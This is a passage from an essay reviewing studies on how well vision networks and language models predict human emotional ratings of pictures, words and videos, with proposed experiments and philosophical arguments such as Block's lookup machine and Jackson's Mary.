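Accuracy varied a lot between kinds of picture. In the second set, the average correlation was 0.88 for faces and 0.45 for art, probably in large part because people disagree more about art. Predictions for individuals were also weaker (0.40 on average for valence), especially for people with unusual tastes. An equation fitted to faces was almost useless for the OASIS pictures (0.06), but one fitted to landscapes in either set could predict the beauty of landscapes in the other (about 0.46).

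The method can predict ratings better when the pictures are less varied. Yonekura and colleagues asked Japanese adults to rate pictures of built spaces that contained no people or text, and collected about 120 ratings per picture. A regression on features from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures with captions, accounted for 86.5 percent of the variation in valence and 80.7 percent in arousal.

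### Adding language to the training

CLIP learned by matching 400 million pictures to their captions. In tests by Conwell and colleagues, its best version explained 87.0 percent of the explainable variance, 14 points more than the best purely visual network. But CLIP also learned from hundreds of times as many pictures as a standard object recogniser, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the captions helped.

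The SLIP networks allow a fairer test. Researchers at Facebook trained them on the same 15 million captioned pictures, using the same three network designs, but varied what the networks had to learn. Some learned only from the pictures, some only matched pictures to captions, and some did both. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) used these networks in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* to predict how beautiful people found the OASIS pictures. The networks that did both explained 6.7 percentage points more of the explainable variance than those that learned only from pictures (95 percent confidence interval 3.7 to 9.6). The networks that only matched pictures to captions explained about 1 point more than the picture-only networks, a difference that could easily be chance.

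Language helps, but only modestly when everything else stays the same. The largest OpenAI network scored 12 points higher than the largest SLIP network on average across the four sets of ratings, although both had learned from captions. The difference probably comes from the quantity and variety of OpenAI's data.

The gain of 6.7 points may come from people's testimony in the captions, rather than from language making the networks better at describing a scene. Captions on the internet often include a verdict, as in "a picture of a beautiful sunset", so a network that learns to match such captions to pictures is learning which pictures people call beautiful. Training a version of SLIP on captions without evaluative words could distinguish between the two explanations.

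### Replacing the picture with a caption

The same preprint also reports a test of how well beauty ratings can be predicted from a caption alone. The researchers used CLIPCap, which converts CLIP's output for a picture into a form that the language model GPT-2 can use to write a caption. When GPT-2 had the converted picture, its features explained up to 85.3 percent of the explainable variance in beauty ratings, about the same as CLIP's own. When GPT-2 received only the finished caption, the figure fell to 38.6 percent. Counts of the words in the caption explained 19.4 percent.

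The researchers repeated the test with two other captioning programs and two other text encoders, the models that turn a caption into numbers for the regression. The table shows how much of the explainable variance each combination explained. The picture itself explained 82.7 percent.

| Captions written by | Encoded by GPT-2 | Encoded by GPT-2 XL | Encoded by SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPCap | 38.6% | 38.5% | 51.6% |
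| CLIP-Caption-Reward | 46.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% |
| GIT | 42.4% | 47.8% | 59.9% |

In the first row, replacing GPT-2 with SBERT raises the score by 13 points, even though the captions are identical. SBERT's training makes it better at summarising the meaning of a whole sentence. The 38.6 percent score therefore depends heavily on how GPT-2 encoded the captions. Every score in the table is a lower limit on what the captions contain, because a better encoder might extract more.

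Better captions also helped. With SBERT, switching from CLIPCap to GIT added 8 points. All these tools date from 2022 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the far more detailed captions that current models can write.

The 82.7 percent explained from the image is also a questionable benchmark, because it comes from CLIP, which learned from captions that may express feelings. The best network trained only on pictures explained 74.6 percent. The best captions fall about 15 points short of that network, compared with 23 points short of CLIP.

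### Poor captions or feelings beyond words

Conwell and colleagues suggest that the gap between predictions from a picture and predictions from its caption could measure how much of an experience of beauty is hard to put into words. They also note that some descriptions convey beauty better than others. A short caption like "a lake with mountains in the background" fits thousands of photographs, some stunning and some dull, while a longer one might mention the mist, the low orange light and the reflection in the water.

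Some results on other tasks suggest that better captions would close part of the gap. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used captions to predict people's brain responses to pictures and their judgments of how similar pictures are. Machine-written captions sometimes did better than human ones, and one good description could predict brain responses as well as the average of several poorer ones. Captions could also predict the similarity judgments better than features from vision networks. But people can see that two beaches are alike without finding them equally beautiful, so this result may not carry over to feelings.

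Researchers could test this by having a current multimodal model describe each picture in 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, then plotting the accuracy of the predictions against caption length. If accuracy keeps rising towards the accuracy achieved with the picture itself, the old captions were just too short. If it levels off well below that, ordinary description leaves something out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that captions of 25, 50, 100 and 200 words explain 60, 68, 72 and 74 percent. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before (8, 4 and then 2 points), so if the pattern continues, longer captions will never pass 76 percent. With the picture at 83 percent, captions would always fall at least 7 points short. Scores of 60, 68, 75 and 81 percent would instead show no sign of a limit below the picture's score.

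Length is only a rough measure of a caption's quality, since a model can fill 400 words with repetition. To measure quality separately, researchers could show people a caption and ten similar pictures and ask which picture the caption describes. A good caption lets most people pick the right one. This test has the advantage of not mentioning feelings.

The captions also have to avoid stating the reaction. *Robust Image Emotion Classification via Multi-Level Affective Captioning* (2025) describes a method that uses GPT-4o to write captions meant to convey a picture's emotion. Such captions help classify pictures, but they would invalidate the caption-length test. Longer captions have more room for words like "bleak" or "lonely", so the curve could rise because the captions name the feeling. These words can be removed, as Urano and Thompson's panel did with human captions, but a captioner can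 also hint at a feeling through its choice of details, such as a single shoe lying in the road.

Text that openly reports feelings can predict emotions better than pictures can. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) trained versions of CLIP to identify the emotions in social media posts. Models given only the text scored about 0.50, models given only the image about 0.30, and models given both 0.51. Replacing the image with a random one made no difference to the combined model, so it was evidently not using the picture. The caption-length test needs the same control, with each caption replaced by one from a different picture. If these mismatched captions predict the ratings at all, something is wrong with the analysis.

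If the curve levels off, the text encoder could be the cause, since many encoders cut off long passages or compress them into a fixed number of features. Researchers could check by switching encoders and by having one group of people rate the captions without seeing the pictures. If their ratings match those of people who saw the pictures, the captions contained enough information and the encoder lost it. If the ratings don't match, the captions are insufficient even for readers who can draw on a lifetime of seeing lakes and streets to imagine the scene.

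In one sense, words can fully describe any digital photograph, because someone could write out the colour of every pixel, but nobody would feel anything on reading the list. A levelling-off would therefore reflect the kind of description people normally give and understand, and wouldn't prove that the missing part can't be put into words.

### Models that rate pictures directly

The regression method needs hundreds of rated pictures. Current multimodal models don't, because a researcher can show them a picture and ask for a number. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Emulate Human Normative Judgments on Emotional Visual Scenes* (Romeo and Testolin, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 1,356 NAPS pictures ten times each. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), 17 newer models rated all 900 OASIS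 pictures. The table compares some results from both studies with those of the object recognisers and of Gemini 3 Flash, the best rater in the study by Nowicki and colleagues.

| Predictor | Pictures | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average object recogniser, with regression | OASIS | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly (rank correlation) | NAPS | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, asked directly | NAPS | 0.93 | 0.74 |
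| Median of 17 models, asked directly | OASIS | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The multimodal models predict valence much better than the object recognisers do. Claude Opus 5 did best of the 17, with a correlation of 0.923, which is about 87 percent of the explainable variance. The average object recogniser explained 45 percent on the same pictures and ratings.

For arousal, the median model did no better than an average object recogniser with a fitted equation. Perhaps fitting the equation captured what raters meant by "arousal", a less familiar idea than pleasantness, while the models had to infer it. How researchers collect the answers also seems to matter. Ogg and colleagues averaged twenty runs of GPT-4o, an older model, and got a correlation of 0.81 on the same OASIS pictures, whereas Ridoy and colleagues took a single answer per picture.

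Memorised ratings are less of a concern with NAPS than with most picture sets. Romeo and Testolin note that the pictures are available only on request, so the models were probably not trained on them. The published average ratings could still have been in the training text, but a model would have had trouble matching them to pictures it had not been trained on.

Romeo and Testolin found that the models' answers often included a statement that the rating was a guess at how people would typically react. Such statements aren't a reliable guide to what happens inside a model, but they fit the other results. GPT-4o's errors were larger on pictures that people disagreed about, and the models' repeated answers varied less than the answers of different people. Newer models also tend to exaggerate differences between pictures. For all 17 models in the study by Ridoy and colleagues, when the human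 ratings of two pictures differed by one point, the model's ratings differed by more on average, up to 1.39 points.

A model can match average ratings closely and still predict poorly how people differ. Ridoy and colleagues asked the models to rate each picture as a young, middle-aged or older adult, then compared the changes in their ratings with the real age differences among the 822 human raters. After controlling for how pleasant each picture was overall, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, while the highest possible given the uncertainty in the human data was 0.595. When rating as an older adult, the models lowered their valence ratings of 54 pleasant but sensitive pictures by 0.85 points on average. Older participants rated these pictures 0.44 points higher than younger ones did, although only 41 of the participants were 60 or over.

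The study does not show that the models made this mistake because they have never been old. Young people have never been old either, and the researchers did not ask them to guess how older people would rate the same pictures. If young people made the same mistake, the models may simply have picked up a common stereotype.

### Prediction without feeling

Vessel, who worked on the 180-network study, says in a news item from his college, CCNY in New York, that the networks are machines that "only see and cannot feel". If he is right, seeing without feeling is enough to predict more than half of what can be predicted about people's average reactions to pictures, and nearly three quarters with the best purely visual network.

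If a multimodal model predicts people's reactions to photographs much better than a text-only model does, the gain is little evidence that the multimodal model has had feelings, because images also improve predictions by networks that have no feelings.

The variance that the networks fail to predict is no better as evidence about whether predicting feelings requires having had them. The best purely visual network left 27 percent of the explainable variance unexplained, which someone might attribute to its lack of feelings, but CLIP reduced this to 13 percent with more data and some captions.

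A critic can reply that the networks did not predict feelings on their own. The features of a picture of a snarling dog do not include the label "unpleasant", so the regression had to learn which features go with unpleasantness from 899 other pictures rated by people who have feelings. On this view, the experiment shows that human feelings follow visible patterns, but the knowledge of what those patterns feel like still came from humans.

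The reply is correct about where the ratings came from, and it rules out the claim that vision alone produces knowledge of feelings. But the untrained networks were given exactly the same ratings and regression and did far worse, so a predictor also needs a good way of sorting what is in the pictures. The reply shows that someone must have had the feelings and reported them, as in the dating experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, but not that the predictor must have had them.

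Models that rate pictures directly do without the regression, but human feelings still reach them through testimony instead of fitted weights.

Researchers could measure how much the ratings contribute by fitting the regression to 10, 50, 200 and then 899 rated pictures and seeing how quickly the accuracy rises. They could also use the method that Khan and colleagues used for smells and find, without using any ratings, the axis along which a network's features vary most. If pleasant pictures lay towards one end of that axis, a handful of ratings would be enough to tell which end.

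## Language models trained with and without images

A vision network can predict a reaction only when it is given the picture. Someone who has seen wasps can predict how people feel about them from the word alone, and a language model trained on images as well as text might likewise predict feelings from words better than one trained only on text. The ideal test would compare two models of the same size, trained in the same way on the same text, with one also trained on images. Both would predict people's feelings from the same written descriptions.

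*Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains how to interpret such comparisons. If a text-only model and one with sensory training don't measurably differ, there is little basis for claiming that sensory training matters for the question studied. If they do differ, they can't be equally good models of the human mind, and new human data should eventually show which is better.

Nobody seems to have run the ideal test on feelings. The published studies compare models that differ in several ways at once, or they change a model's input during the test instead of its training data.

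### Learning from images and receiving one

For a machine, learning from images is the nearest thing to a past encounter, while receiving a picture during the test is sensory access. Researchers can separate the two by testing the multimodal model twice, once with text and once with pictures:

effect of training = multimodal model given text − text-only model given text

effect of input = multimodal model given pictures − multimodal model given text

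Suppose a text-only model's predictions from captions correlate with human ratings at 0.80, and a multimodal model's at 0.81 from captions and 0.88 from pictures. The multimodal model's advantage is 0.08, but 0.07 of that comes from being given the picture during the test. A researcher who compares only the 0.80 and the 0.88 could easily credit the whole advantage to training on images. If the models also come from different companies, even the remaining 0.01 combines the effect of training on images with the effects of every other difference between the models.

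The SLIP networks had well-matched training, but the researchers varied the language instead of the images and tested the networks on pictures.

### Word ratings and their ceiling

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, which learned from text, with GPT-4, which also learned from images. The models rated 4,442 English words on 18 scales, including valence, arousal, and how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each sense or part of the body. The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added two Google models, the text-only PaLM and the multimodal Gemini.

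All four models received only words, so the study meets one condition of the ideal test. When the team asked how strongly "you" experience a word, the models replied that they had no body. The team therefore asked about "human beings", so the models had to predict what people would say.

The table gives rank correlations with average human ratings. The first four rows come from the published version and the last three from the preprint.

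| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Dominance (how much in control the word makes people feel) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Across the sensory and motor scales in the preprint, the median correlation was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on many scales, but only slightly better on the three that concern feelings.

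There was little room for improvement on valence. Xu and colleagues compared the human ratings with an older set of human norms and found a correlation of 0.93 for valence, the same as GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's was only 0.03 lower. For arousal, the two human sets correlated at just 0.62, slightly below both models. These figures aren't strict ceilings, because both sets contain noise and the raters may have received different instructions. Still, the study could hardly have detected any benefit images might have for predicting feelings.

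Unless GPT-3.5 was repeating published ratings, its score shows that a model can predict the valence of common words very well without training on images. PaLM, also trained only on text, reached just 0.78, but a lack of images is a poor explanation for its lower score because GPT-3.5 lacked them too. The scale also measures something slightly different from a feeling, since it defines valence as value or worth, meaning whether people consider the thing good or bad.

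### Whether images caused GPT-4's gains

Xu and colleagues argue that GPT-4's gains on the other scales are linked to its training on images. They measured how visual each scale is by correlating its human ratings with ratings of how strongly people experience the same words by sight. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. In the preprint, the more visual a scale was, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across the 18 scales.

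The published version measures the gains with Fisher's transformation, which stretches correlations near 1, where further improvement is harder:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

On this measure, valence gained 0.19 (from 0.90 to 0.93) and ease of imagining gained 1.26 (from 0.26 to 0.91). The degree to which a scale is visual explained 70 percent of the variation in gains between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 26 percent between PaLM and Gemini.

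A general improvement would not obviously favour visual scales. The preprint also tested whether another sense would explain the gains equally well, for example by measuring each scale's relation to taste instead of sight. The pattern was strongest for sight and weakened as the reference scale became less visual. This is fairly good evidence that the gains are related to visual meaning.

But GPT-4 also improved on taste, where pictures should help least. The published version compares how well a model agrees with individual people to how well people agree with one another. On taste, GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short of human agreement, while GPT-4 fell only 0.05 short. Photographs of food may teach a model something about which words people associate with taste, but Gemini also learned from images and fell 5.03 short, hardly better than PaLM at 5.46. Something besides images probably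 made GPT-4 better on taste.

GPT-3.5's score for ease of imagining is also suspiciously low, because words for concrete things are usually easy to imagine and GPT-3.5 rated concreteness fairly well. It may have misinterpreted the question or used the scale badly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which Wu and colleagues trained models further on part of the Lancaster Norms, the source of the sensory and motor ratings. The models' ratings of other words improved substantially. A low score can therefore come from difficulty in turning what a model has learned into the requested number.

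Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of images because OpenAI and Google disclose too little about training. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, an open model that accepts only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. If DeepSeek-V3 also learned from text alone, and if it matches GPT-4 on the visual scales, a model can make these gains without images.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, call language models a powerful tool for separating what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts. Comparing models could do this only if they differ in little besides the kind of data they were trained on. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans vs. Large Language Models*, asked 25 people and five models to imagine faces from written descriptions and rate them for valence, trustworthiness and ten other qualities.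 Overall, Claude 3.5's ratings matched people's best and GPT-3.5's matched them worst. Learning from images could explain this result, but newer models being better at most things could explain it equally well.

### Videos and their captions

Du and colleagues gave models three emotional videos at a time, or captions of them, and asked which one differed most from the other two in emotional content. The text-only Llama-3.1 made 5.5 million choices from captions, and the multimodal Qwen2-VL made 7.1 million from the videos.

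The researchers converted each model's choices into a map that gives every video 30 numbers, none of them negative. They adjusted the numbers until this formula predicted the choices as well as possible:

P(*i* and *j* are most alike) = exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ)]

Here *x*ᵢ is the list of numbers for video *i*, and the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. Two videos with high numbers in the same places, perhaps for fear, get a high total, so the formula predicts that the model will pick the third as the odd one out.

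Five people had watched the same videos in a brain scanner. Videos close together on Qwen2-VL's map tended to produce similar brain activity, and this match was stronger than for Llama's map or for maps based on people's own emotion ratings. Du and colleagues conclude that learning from rich visual data is critical for representing emotion as the brain does.

However, this comparison does not separate the effects of training and input. The models also come from different companies, and Llama has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Qwen2-VL has 7 billion.

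Qwen2-VL, the model that received videos, also matched the brain data better. The people in the scanner were watching the screen, so their brain activity reflected movement, faces and scenery as well as feelings. Qwen2-VL's advantage appeared in visual areas, including one that processes motion, and in areas involved in social understanding and memory. Researchers could scan people while they read the captions and see whether Llama then matches their brain activity better. They could also check whether Qwen2-VL keeps its advantage after they account for the features that an ordinary object recogniser extracts.

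Du and colleagues compared the maps with people's emotion categories, and the text-only model, Llama, did slightly better than Qwen2-VL. For each video, they found the centre of each of 27 categories on the map, leaving that video out, and checked whether its own category was among the three nearest centres. This test succeeded for 72.4 percent of videos on Llama's map and 70.1 percent on Qwen2-VL's. Picking three categories at random would succeed 11 percent of the time.

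The gap is about 50 of the 2,166 videos in this test. If the two models' errors were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. So the result is better evidence that captions were roughly sufficient for this task than that they were superior to video.

Llama also had considerable help from people who had watched the videos. Twenty people had described each video, and every trial used one of their captions, chosen at random. Over millions of trials, Llama's map therefore drew on twenty viewers' choices about what to mention. The captions may still have left out details that matter for some emotions. Qwen2-VL separated romance from sexual desire and picked out anxiety in videos of extreme sports, while Llama missed these distinctions. Giving Qwen2-VL the captions too would help to show whether it had learned these distinctions from images or saw details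 that the captions omitted.

### Adding a picture to a post

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, a social media study, found that pictures added almost nothing to a post's text. The study varied only whether CLIP received the post's picture. CLIP had been trained on captioned pictures in either case, so the study cannot show what image training contributes.

The study's emotion labels are an unusually good target for predictions about feelings because they came from the 1,101 people who provided the posts, rather than from observers. Individual human readers, given both the text and the picture, scored 0.47 against these labels, so CLIP's 0.51 from the same inputs was not low by human standards.

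The random-picture test also shows roughly how noisy the scores are. CLIP's text-only score changed from 0.50 to 0.51 between the two sets of training runs, although shuffling the pictures could not have affected it. The gain of 0.01 from adding the right picture was no larger than this change.

CLIP might simply be bad at combining words and pictures, so the researchers also tested Qwen3-VL, a multimodal chatbot, without training it on the posts. It scored 0.47 from text alone and 0.49 from text and picture. Adding the picture seemed to raise its scores for disgust (0.29 to 0.35) and sadness (0.57 to 0.61) but slightly lower its score for anger (0.54 to 0.52).

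People often put the emotion of a post into words, so the picture adds little. Both readers and models had more trouble with posts that relied heavily on the picture. GPT-4 judged colours no better from images than from hex codes, which is another case in which the text already contained what the task needed. An average over such items is a poor measure of how much pictures help when the text is less informative.

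### Feelings that models do not mention

Asking for a valence rating tells the model that feelings matter. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) instead tested whether models mention feelings unprompted. It asked 21 models for four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another language model then sorted the answers into four categories: sensing and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, and verbal associations.

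For each category, the researchers calculated the share of each word's answers that belonged to it, then correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words. The best model's average correlation was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did. The human answers were originally in German, which could have lowered the models' scores, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result (0.33 at best, compared with 0.91 between people).

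The same models did far better when they rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better on the ratings but not on the free answers. This resembles how the blind participants could name a fruit's colour but did not use it when sorting fruit.

Training on images evidently doesn't make models' free answers match people's. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all accept images, but emotions came up less in their answers than in people's. The models' answers were also more like one another's than like people's. These results don't show that a lack of felt experience is the cause, because chatbots learn a particular style of answering, which may favour dictionary-like associations. Developers could test this by giving the same words to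 versions of a model from before and after its chat training.

Chlapanis and colleagues also mention a 2021 study by Pezzelle and colleagues, which found that learning from images as well as text brought models' representations closer to human judgments for pairs of concrete words, but helped little with abstract ones. If feelings follow the same pattern, images should improve predictions about the word *spider* more than predictions about *betrayal*.

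### Telling a text-only model to "see"

A text-only model may have learned more about how things look than its usual answers show. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions of 1,024 pictures to Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, and had it continue writing about each one. Sometimes they first told it to imagine seeing what the caption described. They then gave the pictures themselves to DINOv2, a vision network trained only on images, and compared the two models' internal numbers.

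For each item, their measure finds the captions that the language model represents as most similar and the pictures that the vision network represents as most similar, then calculates the share of these neighbours that match. If three of ten match, the item scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all items.

Instructing Qwen3 to see made its neighbours match the vision network's more often and those of a network trained on sounds less often. Instructing it to hear had the opposite effect. Without an instruction, the neighbours of the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried-rice dish, included a species of lizard and a cultural centre. With the instruction to see, the model wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours were other dishes, such as spaghetti with pulled pork.

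The effect depended on the text the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues measured the internal numbers before the model wrote anything, the instruction lowered the match. Rewriting the text without sensory words also lowered it, and so did adding random visual words to the captions. The model apparently had to produce visual details that suited the scene.

A text-only model may do worse when it must answer immediately with a number than when it can describe the thing first. Part of its apparent deficit relative to a multimodal model would then come from the prompt, and a researcher could wrongly attribute that part to a lack of visual training.

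The practical gain so far is small. On yes-or-no questions about pictures, answered from captions alone, the instruction raised the smaller Qwen3-14B's score from 64.8 to 67.1 percent. A closer match with a vision network doesn't guarantee better predictions of feelings. Researchers could test whether the instruction improves those predictions by giving a text-only model neutral captions of the OASIS pictures, with and without the instruction, and comparing its valence ratings with people's.

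### A matched-training experiment

A team could train three versions of the same language model, with the same size, text and number of training steps.

| Version | Captions in training | Pictures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Yes | None |
| Matched | Yes | Each with its own caption |
| Shuffled | Yes | Each with the caption of another picture |

The text-only version needs to be trained on the captions too, because they often contain testimony. If only the multimodal version had them, any improvement from that testimony could look like an improvement from the images.

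The shuffled version controls for the extra computation that pictures require and for any general benefit of processing images. If the matched version beats both others, the likely cause is the connection between what things look like and the words for them. If the matched and shuffled versions do equally well and both beat the text-only one, that connection does not explain the improvement. Wrong pictures might make a model worse, so a difference between the matched and shuffled versions alone would not show that the connection helps.

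Image training must also be able to change how the model handles text. Developers sometimes attach an image module to a finished language model and leave the original weights unchanged, as Meta did when it built Llama 3.2-Vision from Llama 3.1. In that case, the language part of the model cannot have learned anything from the images.

All three versions would then predict reactions from the same written descriptions. Each should do this twice, once giving an immediate rating and once after being told to imagine the scene, so that the result doesn't depend on a weakness in one style of prompt. The matched version could also repeat the test with the pictures, to measure the effect of seeing them separately.

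The test needs some items on which images should help and others on which they should not. A lamprey is an eel-like fish with a round mouth full of teeth, and people who see a close-up may find it much more unpleasant than people who only read "the open mouth of a lamprey". A model trained on such pictures plausibly has an advantage in predicting the viewers' reaction, but it has no obvious advantage in predicting reactions to the smell of sour milk or a friend's betrayal of a secret. If the model trained with images does better on all of these by the same amount, it is probably just a better model overall.

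In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a test of emotion across cultures by having GPT-4.5 answer each item with and without its picture, then discarding items where the answer stayed the same. This method keeps items where the picture leads GPT-4.5 from a right answer to a wrong one, and it makes the selection depend on one model's abilities.

Human raters would be a better guide. One group could rate the written descriptions and another the pictures, and the team could treat the items on which the groups differ widely as those where seeing matters. Some large differences will arise by chance, so the team should select the items with half of the ratings and score the models against the other half.

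The number of items matters because the models will probably make very similar predictions. Suppose two versions correlate with human ratings at 0.85 and 0.87, and with each other at 0.95. A test would then need nearly 500 items to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The team should also train each version several times from different random starting points, since training the same version twice can produce different results.

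Repeating the experiment with more text would help explain any gain. Xu and colleagues suggest that language alone is an inefficient way to learn about the senses. If the matched version's advantage shrinks as all three versions are trained on more text, the pictures mostly helped the model learn faster what the text also contains. If the advantage stays the same, the text may lack something that the pictures supply.

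## Whether any behavioural test can settle the question

If a team ran the matched-training experiment perfectly, and the text-only version predicted people's ratings as well as the version trained on images, the team would know that training on images hadn't improved the predictions. But a sceptic could reply that the experiment measures only the models' output, which can't reveal whether a model knows how anything feels.

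### Testing the limits of language with language

Sean Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, develops this objection for text-only models. His argument runs as follows:

1. To test a text-only model, researchers must give it text and read text back, so they have to express the task in language.
2. If language can express the task, a model could in principle learn to do it from language alone.
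3. Passing the test therefore never shows that a model has the experience that people may draw on for the same task.
4. If language truly can't express an experience, nobody can write a test of it for such a model.

Trott compares this to learning a map without knowing the territory. In the sentence "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke", a reader may draw on experience of rocks and vases to work out that "it" is the vase. A language model can get the same answer from word statistics. The same question would then measure different abilities in people and in models.

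A model could learn whatever language can express if it had all the text that anyone could write, but it can learn only from text that exists. Next week's lottery numbers are easy to write down, yet no model can learn them from anything written so far. Similarly, a SMILES string can specify a newly made molecule without describing its smell. If nobody has written down how pleasant people find that smell, a model has to infer it from text about other molecules.

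A text-only model can fail a test made of language, so such tests can find the limits of language. But a pass is still weak evidence of experience, since the model could succeed by analogy with molecules that people have described.

People can also rate experiences they can't describe. Trott quotes William James, who wrote that the truths revealed by nitrous oxide fade as a person comes round, and that any remaining words prove to be nonsense. But someone who has just inhaled the gas can presumably rate how pleasant it was, and a researcher can ask a model to predict the rating. Such a test covers valence, but not whatever distinguished the experience from other equally pleasant ones.

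Trott doesn't conclude that testing is pointless. He wants researchers to keep altering tasks to expose shortcuts.

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) also argue that a model's apparent grasp of meaning comes from human experience. In their diagram, people can learn about the world by experiencing it or by consulting what others have written, while a model has only text. An answer counts as sound if an idealised person could have reached it from reliable sources. A model could therefore always give sound answers without any experience of its own. However, the diagram assumes that models lack direct access to the world, so it isn't independent evidence that they lack it.

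### A machine that looks up its answers

Trott's argument relies on the possibility that two systems give the same answers for entirely different reasons. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives an extreme example, which philosophers often call Blockhead.

People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, because English has finitely many words and typing takes time. An enormous team could pick out the conversations in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would, and record them on tape. When someone types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After each new remark, it searches for conversations that match everything typed so far.

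The machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the team did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. The argument also extends beyond typed conversation. A digital camera can produce only finitely many different pictures, so a robot could in principle look up a response to every possible sequence of them.

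The equivalent machine for affect prediction would store a human rating for every stimulus. It would predict the ratings perfectly, and the feelings behind its answers would be those of the people who gave the ratings. Such a machine is easy to build for single words. One-byte ratings for 126,397 English words, the number in the machine-made set released in 2024, would take about an eighth of a megabyte.

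For longer texts, storage quickly becomes a problem. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a memorising machine could keep up a conversation. Speech conveys roughly 17 bits of information per second, so every extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. The longest conversation the machine can manage is:

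length in seconds = log₂(storage in bits) / 16.7

A machine with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds. One the size of the universe, with a storage density that Shieber calls a gross overestimate, would last 37 seconds. If signals also need time to cross the machine, the limit is about 27 seconds.

The same arithmetic applies to written descriptions of stimuli. At Shieber's five bits per word, there are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, possible 20-word descriptions. A table with a one-byte rating for each, stored at a terabit per cubic centimetre, would fill a cube about 20 kilometres on a side. For 40-word descriptions, the table would be far larger than the Sun. A model that does well on a random sample of newly written descriptions can't be looking up a stored rating for each one.

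A random sample can provide strong evidence about untested stimuli. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, considers a machine that can handle at most half of all possible conversations. Its chance of handling more than 750 of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations is below 1 in 10²⁷.

Block replies to the storage problem that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition, even if the machine could never fit in the universe. Shieber accepts this. But someone who treats accurate predictions as evidence of experience isn't offering a definition. A machine that can't physically exist doesn't explain a real machine's predictions, so its logical possibility is no reason to dismiss the evidence.

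Experiments also suggest that language models don't work by looking up stored answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes one in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time. They then changed which code went with which name but preserved the relations between the colours. The model could no longer rely on pairs it had memorised, but it still scored 36 percent. When they shuffled the pairs randomly, it scored 13 percent.

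*Representation in large language models* argues that even if models look up answers approximately, they use learned features of their inputs to do it, so approximate look-up isn't a genuine alternative to having representations. For example, a translation program that has learned that *kitten* is *chaton* in French might also translate *kitty* as *chaton*, because the two English words share letter pairs.

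New stimuli and limited storage rule out Block's machine as an explanation of real results, but they don't rule out an unfeeling system that predicts feelings by analogy with similar stored cases, which needs far less storage. A storage limit also doesn't exclude every unfeeling predictor in principle. Block also imagines a computer that works out what a person would do by calculating the movements of all the particles in their body. It would solve the same equations repeatedly instead of storing more answers, and he thinks it wouldn't be intelligent either.

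### What Mary could predict

What people gain from experience determines whether a lack of it could ever affect a prediction. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room but has learned all the physical facts about colour and colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out.

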